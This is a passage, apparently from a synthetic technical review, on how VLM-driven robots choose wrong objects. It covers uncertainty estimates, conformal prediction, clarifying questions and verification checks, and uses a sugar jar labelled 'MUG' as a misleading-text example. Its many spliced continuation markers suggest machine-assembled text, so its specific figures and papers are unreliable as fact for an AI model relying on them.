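The share of failures caused by wrong choices can mislead because it also depends on how often the robot fails for other reasons. If Agarwal and colleagues fixed all 13 physical failures and nothing else changed, grounding and reasoning would cause 100% of the remaining failures instead of 13%, although the robot would choose no worse than before. Conversely, a robot that rarely manages to touch anything will make few wrong grasps, even if it often chooses the wrong object. To measure how often a robot chooses wrongly, researchers have to divide the number of wrong choices by the number of times it had a choice.

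Comparisons within a study are much safer because the robot, scenes and scoring stay the same. SmolVLA's fall in reach from 100% to 2% can be attributed to the unfamiliar pairings, and the extra wrong choices in cluttered scenes to the clutter or to something else that changed with it. The difference between SmolVLA's 31 episodes and FEIJOA's one trial can't be attributed to any single cause, since the model, training, robot and tasks all differed. None of these experiments tested misleading text, so their rates leave out the errors described in the previous section.

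Simulation may at least rank policies in the same order as real tests. Guru and colleagues compared success rates in simulated clutter with those from 295 real episodes and found the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.79. However, they compared only five policies, and they measured overall success rather than how often the policies chose the wrong object.

### From an image score to a robot

Image benchmarks are cheaper than robot trials and test the choice of object separately, so it would be useful if they predicted what a robot will do. *Point-It-Out* (2025) has a VLM locate a named object or part in about 230 questions, show where to act in 270, and draw a path for a robot arm in 100. For the first two kinds of question, it compares the model's point or box with an outline drawn by a person. The images come from homes, kitchens, roads and robot recordings.

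The rankings changed even between these image tasks. Molmo-7B and Qwen2.5-VL were among the best at locating objects but drew poor paths, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did well at both. Every model was worse at marking a part, such as a handle, than at marking a whole object, so a VLM could choose the right mug and still send the gripper to a bad place on it. *Point-It-Out* sensibly advises developers to choose a model by its score on the kind of question closest to their robot's task. But the scores come from images alone and don't show that a higher-scoring model makes a robot more successful.

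FEIJOA's grounding was exactly right on 94.2% of queries, but the robot completed 70% of its tasks. Two of the failures came from grounding and reasoning, and without them it would have completed at most 74%. Some newer VLMs did about as well on the same queries when given every image from the scan. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.1% and GPT-6 Astra 93.2%, and both answered all the spatial queries correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.6%. A developer would have good reason to avoid a model that scores far lower, but a few more points would do little to help a robot that mostly fails at grasping and placing.

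A VLM's image score is most informative when a robot acts on the VLM's point without checking it again. If the test images resemble the robot's surroundings, such a robot can deliver the right object no more often than the VLM marks it. The score is much less informative about a VLA, because the VLM inside it might point to a mug correctly if asked, while the policy trained on top sends the arm to where the mug used to be.

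## Using the model's own uncertainty to stop before acting

A VLM that marks the right object for 94% of requests still gets 6% wrong, and its accuracy doesn't show which ones. A robot could avoid many of these errors if it could tell when a choice was doubtful and abstain, either by declining to act or by asking the person first. This requires a measure of uncertainty that rises when the model is about to choose the wrong object.

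### Scores, stated confidence and repeated answers

The most direct signal of uncertainty is the score a model gives each candidate. Suppose a robot is asked for "the mug nearest the kettle" and its VLM assigns a probability of 0.55 to mug A, 0.38 to B and 0.07 to C. A robot that takes the highest score brings A, which is the wrong mug, but the 0.38 is a warning that B is a serious alternative.

Such numbers work as probabilities only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the choices scored 0.8 are right. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* that Molmo and Qwen2.5-VL were mostly overconfident when they pointed or drew boxes, but that Qwen2.5-VL was generally underconfident when it scored regions already outlined in the image. Many leading VLMs return only a point or a box and don't reveal probabilities for objects.

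A developer can ask the VLM to state its confidence. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-72B rate its confidence about each object from 0 to 1, and used the ratings to decide which objects to check with a person. This method worked little better than checking objects at random. The ratings mostly restated the answers the model had already given, and different objects in the same image often got similar ratings.

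The robot can also query the VLM several times and check whether it marks the same object each time. Repeating the same query reveals near ties. Rewording it, for example as "the mug closest to the kettle", tests whether the choice depends on the phrasing, and slightly changing the image tests whether it depends on small visual details. If each answer were an independent draw from the probabilities above, five answers would all mark mug A only about 5% of the time.

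Agreement between repeated answers is much less useful when the model makes the same mistake every time. If the label "MUG" raised the probability of marking the sugar jar to 0.93, five independent answers would all mark the jar about 70% of the time. Real answers are less independent, because a model that has chosen a look-alike tends to choose it again, and rewording the request leaves the label in view.

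A language model can miss the right answer even when it is run many times. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) ran a model 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counted how often it chose each option. In some cases it never chose the right option, so a robot relying on those counts would have given that option a probability of zero.

### Judging a model by its record on similar requests

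Scores, stated confidence and repeated answers all come from the model that made the choice, so they can share its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate uncertainty from how well the VLM has done on similar requests. Their method needs only the VLM's answers and a calibration set of images and referring expressions labeled with the correct objects.

For a new request, their program compares the candidate with each calibration example in three ways: by the wording, by a CLIP comparison that relates words to images, and by visual appearance. If the three distances are $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, the example gets the weight

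$$w = e^{-10(d_1+d_2+d_3)}$$

An example at a distance of 0.05 on all three measures gets a weight of 0.22, while one at 0.20 gets 0.0025 and hardly counts.

The program uses the weighted examples to estimate how often such an object is the target ($t$), how often the VLM marks a true target ($h$) and how often it marks something else by mistake ($f$). If the VLM has marked the candidate, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is the right one:

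$$p = \frac{h\,t}{h\,t + f\,(1-t)}$$

With invented values of 0.2 for $t$, 0.8 for $h$ and 0.15 for $f$, the result is 0.57. The VLM's record suggests it is wrong more than four times in ten, even if it marked the mug without any sign of doubt. A final step adjusts these probabilities to match the accuracy observed on the calibration set.

The method also separates two reasons for doubt. The VLM may have a poor record on many similar examples, or there may be too few similar examples to judge. In the second case, a high estimate deserves less trust.

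The table shows how often the top-ranked object was right and, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well the probabilities ranked right objects above wrong ones. RefCOCO contains ordinary photographs, and RoboRefIt contains scenes for robot grasping.

| | Top choice right, VLM alone | Top choice right, with the estimate | Ranking, VLM alone | Ranking, with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo, RefCOCO test A | 78.3% | 79.6% | 69.5 | 80.9 |
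| Molmo, RefCOCO test B | 67.7% | 70.2% | 41.5 | 57.2 |
| Molmo, RoboRefIt test A | 66.9% | 69.1% | 44.4 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, RoboRefIt test A | 76.4% | 77.7% | 60.3 | 77.1 |

The VLM's choices are only slightly more accurate, but the robot is much better at detecting which ones are likely to be wrong. After the final adjustment, the predicted probabilities also closely matched the observed accuracy across models and datasets.

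In the same experiments, querying the VLM on five altered copies of each image gave a better ranking than the surrogate estimate in all four RefCOCO comparisons, even though repeated answers can share mistakes. For Molmo on test A, for example, it scored 82.5 against 80.9. It also takes about five times as many VLM calls. Combining the two methods raised the score to 88.3, so the VLM's record and its consistency seem to provide different information.

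The calibration examples have to resemble what the robot will see. When Zhang and colleagues tested Molmo on RoboRefIt, calibrating on RefCOCO raised the ranking score from 44.4 to only 53.2, while calibrating on RoboRefIt raised it to 66.6. Calibrating on RoboRefIt helped even less when they tested Molmo on RefCOCO, where its score fell from 69.5 to 69.3 on test A and rose from 41.5 to 44.9 on test B. About 1,000 images were enough for a useful estimate.

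A jar labelled "MUG" is a difficult case for this method. If the calibration set contains similar jars, the VLM's record on them will count against it. Otherwise, the closest examples may be ordinary mugs, on which the VLM did well. The CLIP comparison may make this more likely because CLIP also responds to the label. The researchers tested the method with image noise, black patches, typing errors and unusual rewordings, none of which resembles a misleading label.

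### Fewer wrong objects on a Fetch robot

Zhang and colleagues also tried the estimate on a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. They set up ten scenes, five of them heavily cluttered, with seven objects in each, and gave the robot instructions such as "pick all medical objects". The robot could grasp an object, move one out of the way or ask a person. The table shows the number of failures in 70 trials per system.

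| | Grounding failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 with the researchers' perception software | 28 | 3 |
| Uncertainty threshold, Qwen2.5-VL writes the questions | 9 | 2 |
| Uncertainty threshold, GPT-5.1 writes the questions | 2 | 0 |
| Planner that weighs questions against actions, with Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | 2 |

GPT-5.1 could ask questions too, but it often chose an object too early. Better perception software didn't help, which supports the researchers' view that overconfidence was the main problem. The elaborate planner did about as well as a simple threshold, and changing the model that wrote the questions made a bigger difference than changing the planner. The estimator was trained only on public datasets, so it needed no data from the robot's own room.

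However, the 70 trials came from only ten scenes, and objects in the same scene can fail together, so the result is less certain than if it came from 70 independent trials. The researchers also made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so part of the gain comes from clarifying vague requests rather than correcting misreadings of clear ones.

### Conformal prediction with three mugs

Even a good probability doesn't tell the robot where to draw the line between acting and asking. Conformal prediction sets that line from past cases. It produces a shortlist that contains the right object at a chosen average rate, and Ren and colleagues introduced it to language-based robot planning with a system called KnowNo. The robot's designer chooses an accepted error rate $e$ and collects $n$ calibration cases in which the right object is known. The procedure is then:

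1. For each calibration case, subtract the probability that the model gave the right object from 1. A high score means that the model came close to dismissing the right object.
2. Sort the $n$ scores from smallest to largest.
3. Find the cutoff $q$, which is the score at rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-e) \rceil$. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new request, keep every candidate with a probability of at least $1-q$.
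5. Act if exactly one candidate remains. Otherwise, ask.

With 19 calibration cases and an accepted error rate of 0.1, the rank is $20 \times 0.9 = 18$. If the 18th smallest score is 0.70, the robot keeps candidates with a probability of at least 0.30. Mugs A (0.55) and B (0.38) stay on the shortlist, while mug C (0.07) drops out. The robot asks which of the two the speaker means, and the speaker chooses B.

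*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains why the rank matters. If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks when all the scores are sorted together. The chance that it is no higher than the 18th smallest old score is therefore

$$\frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{18}{20} = 90\%$$

and whenever that happens, the right object is on the shortlist.

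This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A poor model produces high calibration scores, which raise $q$ and lengthen the shortlists, so the robot asks more often. A small calibration set limits how low the target error rate can be, because the rank can't exceed $n$. With 19 cases the lowest target is 5%, and a target of 1% takes at least 99 cases.

### Why the labelled jar gets through

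Now suppose the jar's label misleads the model, which gives the jar a probability of 0.93, mug B 0.04, A 0.02 and C 0.01. Because the label has made the model confident in the wrong object, only the jar reaches 0.30 and makes the shortlist, so the robot takes it without asking.

The calculation assumed that the new scene was like the 19 calibration scenes. If none of those contained a misleading label, the right mug's score of 0.96 is probably the highest of the 20 scores, rather than equally likely to take any rank, so the 90% no longer applies.

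The designer could add scenes with misleading labels to the calibration set. Suppose three of the 19 cases are like this, and the model gives the right object a probability of only 0.03 in each. Their scores of 0.97 take the top three ranks, so the cutoff rises to 0.97 and the robot keeps every candidate with a probability of at least 0.03. It would then keep both the jar and mug B, and ask. But it would also keep all three mugs in the original scene without a label, and would ask much more often about ordinary requests. Even then, the guarantee would hold only if misleading labels were about as common in the home as in the calibration set, and nobody can promise that when an attacker may be placing them.

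Even without an attacker, the 90% target is an average over requests. A robot meets it exactly if it shortlists the right object in all of 90 easy scenes and none of 10 difficult ones. The error rate can also exceed 10% among the actions the robot takes without asking for help. If it acts without asking on 40 requests out of 100, all 10 permitted errors could be among those 40, which would make a quarter of those actions wrong.

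The average is also taken over possible sets of calibration cases, so the true rate for a particular set can be lower. With 19 cases and this rank, a set has about an 8% chance of giving a true rate below 80%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a stricter cutoff, so that the target would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets. Labelling 400 single-step examples took about an hour and a half.

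### From plans in words to objects in an image

KnowNo chooses between plans rather than image regions. A language model receives a written description of the scene and proposes up to four next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave. The program adds a fifth option for "none of these", reads the probability the model assigns to each option's letter, and applies the conformal cutoff. For tasks with several steps, calibration uses the lowest probability the model assigned to any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

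On two real robots, the questions made the plans much more reliable:

| | Target | Correct plans without help | Correct plans with KnowNo | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food by a person's preferences | 75% | 41% | 76% | 92% |
| Handling objects in an office kitchen | 85% | 62% | 87% | 67% |

The robot asked in most trials, partly because the researchers left out information or made the instructions ambiguous. A simpler method keeps adding the most likely options until their probabilities reach a chosen total. With that method, the robot had to ask in 81% of the kitchen trials to get the same share of correct plans. In the kitchen, the robot completed 76% of the tasks, below the 85% target, because conformal prediction covered the plan but not the grasp, which could fail even when the plan was correct.

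Ren and colleagues acknowledge that KnowNo's guarantee assumes the written description matches the objects in the scene. This limitation is central to wrong-object errors because, if a detector has listed the sugar jar as a mug, every option KnowNo considers starts from that mistake. Ren and colleagues left uncertainty in the vision model to later work.

*Seeing with Partial Certainty* (2025) applies conformal prediction to a VLM's scores for how well users' descriptions match pictures of rooms, and returns a shortlist of descriptions for each picture. Zhang and colleagues apply conformal prediction to objects in an image, using their surrogate probabilities instead of the VLM's internal scores. One version of their method shortlists at most five objects. It gets good results with very few questions but permanently excludes a target ranked sixth or lower. The other version decides about each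 object separately and asks a question only when both "target" and "not target" remain plausible.

On RoboRefIt, both versions beat a KnowNo-style method built on the VLM's stated confidence, at every limit the researchers set on the number of questions. That method lacked the letter probabilities that the original KnowNo used, so the comparison mainly shows how much conformal prediction depends on its input scores. With poor scores, a robot can still keep the right object on the shortlist, but only by asking about many others.

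### One question about two bottles

Conformal prediction determines when to ask a question, but not which question to ask. *MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) describes a system that combines spoken instructions with pointing gestures and also chooses the question. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose VLM, lists candidate objects with a confidence for each, and a geometric model calculates how well each candidate fits the direction of the finger. The system multiplies the two numbers for each candidate, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

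On 100 real scenes, this method found the right object in 83%. Accuracy was 51% with pointing alone and 46% without pointing, so neither source was good enough by itself. The right object was among the top two candidates in 95% of scenes, so a question that always distinguished between those two could correct most of the errors.

To choose between acting and asking, MIGU keeps the likeliest candidates until they account for at least 90% of the probability. It then compares the value of acting now with the value of acting after a yes-or-no question. If the leading candidate has a probability $b$, success is worth $R$ and a question costs $C$, then a question that fully separates the candidates is worthwhile when

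$$R - C > bR$$

In one of the paper's examples, two bottles had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41. These become 0.57 and 0.43 when rescaled to add up to 1, so the robot should ask a question when the penalty for asking is less than 43% of the value of success. The robot asked, and the answer settled which bottle to fetch.

Across eight tasks run three times each, clarification raised a mobile robot's planning success from 20 to 22 of 24 trials (83.3% to 91.7%). The result is encouraging, but 24 trials are too few to show how much one question usually helps. These success rates are also for plans, not completed deliveries.

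Lu and colleagues use the VLM's confidence without calibrating it, to avoid collecting the large dataset that calibration would need, so MIGU's 90% is not a conformal guarantee. On the invented table, a jar at 0.93 would again be the only candidate left, and the robot would take it. Pointing could prevent this, because the label doesn't affect where the speaker points. If the speaker pointed at mug B, and the gesture fitted B 50 times better than the jar almost half a metre away, B's 0.04 would outweigh the jar's 0.93.

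The wording of the robot's question can also cause an error. Mugs A and B are both plain white, so the robot has to tell them apart by position. If it asks, "Do you mean the one on the left?", a speaker across the table may say yes and mean the other mug. The robot would avoid this confusion by moving its gripper above one mug or showing a picture with that mug outlined. KnowNo, MIGU and the Fetch experiment assume that the person understands the question and answers correctly, so their success rates don't include this kind of mistake.

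### Planners that guess when they could ask

A VLM that plans for a robot could also decide when to ask, without a calibration set or cutoff. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,069 instructions for images from five robotics datasets. Every instruction had a problem that should have stopped the robot, such as a missing object, several equally good matches, or a self-contradictory request. The table gives the percentage of instructions that each model declined or asked about.

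| | All instructions | Object not in the scene | Several objects fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 59.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 47.7% | 3.8% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 16.5% | 31.7% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 9.2% | 23.2% | 1.4% |

When several objects matched the instruction, the models stopped only 2.6% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 never stopped in 420 attempts. GPT-5.4 most often failed by picking one plausible object and proceeding as if the instruction had specified it. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.4 Mini stopped on 14.2% of instructions with reasoning off and 9.8% at the highest setting.

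These instructions were ambiguous or impossible, so picking one of several suitable objects wouldn't count as a wrong-referent error. The result still matters for clear instructions, because a planner that doesn't ask for clarification when two mugs fit equally well is unlikely to ask when it is only slightly uncertain which mug is nearer the kettle.

The standard prompt may have encouraged guessing, since it told the models to describe how they would complete the task and didn't mention declining. When Yeke and colleagues added rules and examples for when to stop, the rate at which the models stopped on a sample of 1,000 tasks rose from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But every instruction in the benchmark called for stopping, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often the new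 prompt would make a robot question a clear request.

### What a question costs

How readily a robot should ask depends on what a mistake would cost. For their planner, Zhang and colleagues set the cost of grasping a wrong object at 5 points and the cost of a question at 2. In a simplified version, the robot either grasps its leading candidate at once or first asks whether it is the right one, and stops if the answer is no. If the candidate is right with probability $p$, grasping at once risks an average loss of $5(1-p)$. The robot should therefore act without asking only when

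$$5(1-p) < 2 \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.6$$

Mug A, at 0.55, falls just below this threshold, so the robot asks. These penalties may suit fetching a mug, since bringing the wrong one only means a second trip. If the robot were about to pour hot water, the penalty for a mistake might be 50 points, which would raise the threshold to 0.96.

At that level the robot would also ask about the labelled jar, but only because 0.93 is just below it. If a label pushed the probability to 0.98, the robot would act without asking, and a level high enough to prevent that would make it ask about nearly every object. People who have to confirm every mug may start saying yes without looking. To catch a confident mistake, the robot needs evidence that doesn't come from the same reading of the same image, such as depth, a second view or another model.

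## Checking the chosen object by independent means

If a VLM gives the labelled sugar jar a probability of 0.93, that choice will pass any confidence test with a threshold below 0.93, but other evidence, such as the jar's distance from the kettle, can still contradict it. A robot can use such evidence before it moves, just before it grasps the object, or after lifting the object but before carrying it away. Stopping early wastes the least effort, but later checks have more evidence because the wrist camera gets a closer view and lifting an object leaves a gap where it stood.

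### How many alarms are real

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 choices and 5% of them are wrong. A checker flags 80% of the wrong choices, but also 10% of the right ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Right object | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The checker misses 10 wrong choices, or 1% of all choices. It raises an alarm on 13.5% of choices, and the share of alarms that are real is

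$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.040}{0.135} \approx 30\%$$

Most alarms are false because right choices are 19 times as common as wrong ones. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 2% would leave 59 alarms, about two-thirds of them real.

If a person answers every alarm correctly, only the 10 missed errors remain. If the robot responds to an alarm by choosing again, it can replace a right object with a wrong one. If its second choice is right 90% of the time, it corrects 36 of the 40 real errors but changes 9 or 10 of the 95 right choices to wrong ones. About 24 choices in 1,000 end up wrong, less than half the original number.

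### Before the robot moves

The most direct way to check a spatial choice is to recompute the relation from depth. A program combines the points that the VLM returned for the mugs and the kettle with depth readings, then calculates each mug's distance from the kettle. If the VLM has marked mug A as the nearest, but the program calculates 20 centimetres for A and 15 for B, the program stops the robot. *VIRO* (2026) builds similar checks into each step of a program that finds objects in images, so that the program can stop when nothing fits the description. The paper proposes robots as a future use.

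A second model can also describe the chosen object. The robot outlines the object in the image, and the model describes it without seeing the instruction, so that it can't just agree with it. A program then compares the description with the instruction. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) uses the same order for systems that generate a picture of the desired result. A VLM first identifies which object differs between the current picture and the generated one, and a separate prompt then compares that object with the instruction.

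A simpler check is to outline the object and ask the model a yes-or-no question. *CoT Referring* (2025) did this with GPT-4o and found it the best model for visual checking, though not for precise locating, so a checker doesn't have to be good at pointing. *TempoGround* (2026) uses two stricter tests. In one, the model sees a number on every object of the target's category and has to pick the number of the object that matches the description. In the other, it has to choose between the target in a green box and a distractor in a red one. With mugs A and B, the second test makes the model compare the two, whereas it could answer "Is this the mug nearest the kettle?" without comparing them.

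Both projects used these checks to filter training data, not to stop robots. VLMs may also be unreliable at such comparisons. *GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) found that even strong closed models struggled when asked to detect, explain and locate a mismatch between an image and a text.

To check whether a label influenced the choice, the robot could blur all writing in the image and have the VLM choose again. If the answer changes from the jar to mug B, the first choice depended on the label. The robot then has reason to stop, but not always to accept the second answer, because some tasks, such as finding ibuprofen, require reading labels. In Hufe and colleagues' experiments, blurring helped CLIP classify pictures with misleading text, but using it as a check before grasping is only a proposal so far.

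Finally, the robot can show the speaker a picture with the chosen object outlined. The speaker knows which object they meant, so they can notice when the robot has used the wrong frame of reference, an error no sensor would detect. The experiments described in the previous section didn't test whether such a picture prevents misunderstandings.

The next table shows what each check should catch in the kitchen scene if it works as intended.

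| Request and wrong choice | Relation from depth | Fresh description | Text blurred | Picture shown to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug nearest the kettle; robot chose A | catches it | misses it, since A and B are both white mugs | misses it | catches it |
| Mug nearest the kettle; robot chose the jar because of its label | catches it, since the jar is 61 cm away | catches it if the description says "jar" | catches it | catches it |
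| Mug farthest from the kettle; robot chose the jar because of its label | misses it, since the jar is farther away than mug C | catches it if the description says "jar" | catches it | catches it |
| Mug on the speaker's left of the kettle; robot used its own left and chose A | misses it if the program uses the same frame | misses it | misses it | catches it |

A robot that stores objects in a map should also look again before approaching one, which the household robot in Iranmanesh and Liu's experiment didn't do. When the VLM in the navigation system *ReMemNav* (2026) reports that the target may be visible in some direction, the system gives the VLM only that view and asks it to verify the target. The robot begins its final approach only if both answers are yes.

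Requiring two checks to confirm an object can remove false targets, but it also rejects more real ones. If each check recognises a real mug 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both recognise it only 81% of the time.

### Just before the grasp

A program has to watch the arm to check a VLA's choice. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) has a VLM plan a path through the image from the instruction, then compares the gripper's position with that path at each step. If the VLM plans a path to mug B and the arm heads for mug A, the gripper moves away from the planned path. This can detect a VLA that doesn't follow the instruction, but it will miss the error if the VLM has also chosen mug A, because the arm will then match the plan.

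*Robot-Aligned 3D Gaussian Splatting for Precise Reaching with Wrist-Camera VLA Policies* (2026) trains a checker separately from the VLA. The checker estimates the distance to the requested object from the wrist camera's image, the instruction and the robot's state. A grasping program can take over only once the robot has stayed close enough. The checker is meant to make the reach precise, but it might also catch a wrong choice. If the robot is asked for mug B but reaches mug A, the checker should still estimate a distance of about 35 centimetres.

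*PLanAR* (Guo, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a proposed grasp. A program plans the grasp using a camera at shoulder height, and a VLM is shown a 3D picture of the gripper in the planned position. The VLM judges whether the grasp targets the right object and whether the gripper would hit anything. If it rejects the grasp, the robot moves its wrist camera closer, detects the object again and plans a new grasp. In the published algorithm, the robot then carries out the new grasp without repeating the check.

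Guo and colleagues tested the check on 50 grasps, counting a grasp as valid only if it picked up the right object without a collision. Gemini 3 Pro judged 77.8% correctly, GPT-5.2 75.9% and GPT-4o 44.4%. These figures can't be used in the calculation above, because they combine misses with false alarms, and wrong objects with collisions. If 70% of the grasps were valid, for instance, a checker that accepted everything would score 70%, and some small models gave nearly the same answer every time. The judgement about the object can also depend on where the gripper is. In one example, GPT-5.2 marked the object as wrong because the gripper seemed to be over bare table.

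The check still seems useful. When Guo and colleagues switched it off in cluttered scenes, success fell sharply, because the robot was more likely to collide with something or pick up a neighbouring object.

A second camera angle can reveal an object hidden from the first, such as a blue handle behind the cereal box, but the model has to use that view. In simulated tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash judged that both gripper fingers were in position around a pudding box, and the gripper closed on nothing. The side view available to the model had shown the box to one side of the fingers.

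A search of papers from 2026 found none that tested a checker that runs before the grasp and reported separately how often it catches wrong objects and how often it rejects right ones. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) comes close, since it reports the share of problems its checker catches and the share of its warnings that are real. However, those problems are risks during the movement, such as when somebody moves the target, rather than wrong objects.

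Researchers could collect the missing rates in simulation, where the right object is known. *VoLo* (2026) compares each VLM verdict with the simulator's record. It logs unfinished tasks that the VLM marks complete separately from finished tasks that it marks incomplete. It also compares the object named for each grasp with the list of correct targets. A VLM first matches different names for the same object, so that "cup" doesn't count as an error when the simulator's list has "mug".

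### How FIT-MAC keeps and corrects its target

FIT-MAC, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, can intervene before and during a VLA's movement. Before each pick-and-place step, it selects an object and stores it as a target lock. It then tracks that object instead of choosing again in every image, which should prevent the kind of switch between bowls described earlier.

If several candidates fit the instruction, a geometric score favours the one nearest the gripper:

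$$S = \text{horizontal distance} + \lambda \times \text{vertical distance}$$

The robot picks the candidate with the lowest score, and $\lambda$ sets how much height matters. The score helps only if the earlier steps have applied the spatial relation correctly. If both A and B remain candidates for "the mug nearest the kettle", A could score lower just because the gripper is closer to it.

While the arm moves, the monitor estimates its confidence in the lock, $\kappa$, and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. It diagnoses a target failure if

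$$\kappa < \tau \quad \text{or the locked object no longer fits the scene or the stated relation}$$

The monitor checks for a failed grasp or placement only if neither is true. A diagnosis doesn't automatically lead to a correction, because the monitor also checks whether the problem persists, how reliable the evidence is, and whether the VLA is making progress.

FIT-MAC corrects a target failure by rebinding, which means repeating the selection and updating the lock. The VLA then continues with the new target. For other failures, a scripted controller moves the arm to the locked object's position, grasps the object and carries it.

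When object positions were changed, OpenVLA's success rose from 0 to 93.4% in the Object suite of LIBERO-PRO, but only to 40.2% in the Spatial suite. The Spatial suite uses the identical black bowls described earlier, so the system has to understand the spatial relation as well as recognise a bowl. That probably explains part of the gap, though placement was also more of a problem in the Spatial tasks.

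### Better object choice or better grasping

Li and colleagues switched off parts of FIT-MAC to see how much each contributed. Every figure here is OpenVLA's success rate over 100 episodes.

| | Object suite, changed positions | Object suite, changed task | Spatial suite, changed positions | Spatial suite, changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All of FIT-MAC | 94% | 86% | 41% | 38% |
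| Without target correction | 70% | 69% | 25% | 41% |
| Without execution correction | 4% | 0% | 5% | 28% |

Target correction added 24 percentage points in the Object suite and 16 in the Spatial suite when positions changed. It didn't help when the Spatial task changed. The scripted controller mattered far more in most conditions, and correcting the target without the controller turned almost no failed episodes with changed positions into successes.

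This doesn't mean that object choice was a minor problem. Even without target correction, FIT-MAC chooses and locks an object at the start, and the scripted controller uses that object's position. Execution correction also includes redirecting the arm to the right object, as well as improving the grasp, because FIT-MAC treats a reach towards the wrong object as an execution failure if the lock is correct. In one logged episode, it locked the right bowl, the VLA approached the wrong one, and the scripted controller took over and finished the task.

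Counting which object the gripper picks up first separates the two effects better. *OA-WAM* (2026) reports this count for a policy that keeps track of individual objects and for a comparison policy. The object-tracking policy grasped a wrong object first in 134 trials, compared with 190 for the other policy, and the right object first in 841 trials, compared with 787. The number of trials with no grasp was nearly the same for both, so the improvement came mainly from choosing the right object more often.

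Li and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, but FIT-MAC clearly intervened more often than necessary. When the objects' appearance changed in the Spatial suite, OpenVLA succeeded in 97% of episodes without FIT-MAC, yet FIT-MAC intervened in 37.8%. These extra interventions did no visible harm to OpenVLA's performance, but they may have harmed that of another VLA, π0.5. In the Object suite with changed appearances, FIT-MAC intervened in every episode, and π0.5's success rate fell from 98% without FIT-MAC to 92% with it.

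Rebinding can also introduce the error it should correct. In one failed episode, the instruction specified the bowl next to the cookie box. Grounding DINO found the candidate bowls, but the VLM chose the one next to the ramekin, and the controller grasped it. The robot moved accurately to the wrong bowl, so a better grasp would not have helped. A program that compared each bowl's measured distance to the cookie box might have caught the mistake.

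### After the lift, before transport

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement of Shared Executable Stacks for Zero-Shot Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation*, check the object's identity before the grasp and again after the lift, when the robot can still put the object back with little harm. Their system, Recursia, highlights the requested object in an image before anything moves. Before the grasp, a VLM compares this image with the current candidate and answers yes, no or unsure. The system can skip this query if the object is already confirmed and hasn't changed.

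After the lift, the VLM receives the original image, any image from the earlier confirmation, and an image of the object now in the gripper. The prompt includes an instruction to consider where the robot grasped the object and which place is newly empty. This is especially useful for identical mugs. If the robot should be holding mug B but the gap is 30 centimetres to the camera's left, the robot has picked up mug A, even though the mug in the gripper looks right.

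The system allows transport only after it has verified the object's identity and the grip, completed the lifting movement and measured a rise of at least 5 centimetres, so a yes from the VLM isn't enough by itself. The check can catch a switch to another object or the accidental grasp of a neighbour, but not a misreading of the original instruction. If the system wrongly highlighted the jar at the start, holding the jar will pass the check.

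A false alarm at this stage can undo a correct grasp, as happened in simulation with an earlier version. The robot had grasped and lifted the right book, but a new visual search found a similar book still on the table. The program treated that book's low position as proof that the lift had failed and opened the gripper. Later attempts to grasp the book failed. The next versions tried to prevent such false alarms by recognising the second book as a known object that hadn't moved.

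On a real robot arm, Recursia completed an average of 66.7% of trials across three tasks, compared with 26.7% for a system that kept its lessons in a written document. The two systems differed in many ways, and Chen and colleagues didn't test the identity check separately, so its contribution is unknown.

PLanAR also checks the result of each action, but its main demonstration involves a lost grasp. Each action has expected effects. For example, after picking up an apple, the robot should be holding it. In a fruit-sorting test, a person took the second fruit out of the gripper and put it back on the table. Two versions without this check carried on as if they still held the fruit. PLanAR detected the loss, tried again, detected another failed grasp, and eventually sorted all three fruits.

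An empty gripper is easier to detect than one holding the wrong mug. The expected effect names an object, so a VLM could detect that the gripper holds a lemon instead of an apple. But a photograph of a white mug in the gripper would look right whether the mug was A or B. Guo and colleagues list wrong objects among the errors their checks should detect, but don't report how often the checks detect them.

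Other outcome checks may ignore a wrong choice of object by design. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) lets its VLM critic count an action as achieved when it meets its stated aim, even if that aim is wrong for the task. If the plan mistakenly includes "grasp mug A", a successful grasp of A can pass. To catch this error, a checker has to compare the held object with the person's instruction.

Repeated checks also create repeated chances for a false alarm. Sorting three objects with PLanAR takes six checks. If each has a 10% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, at least one occurs in

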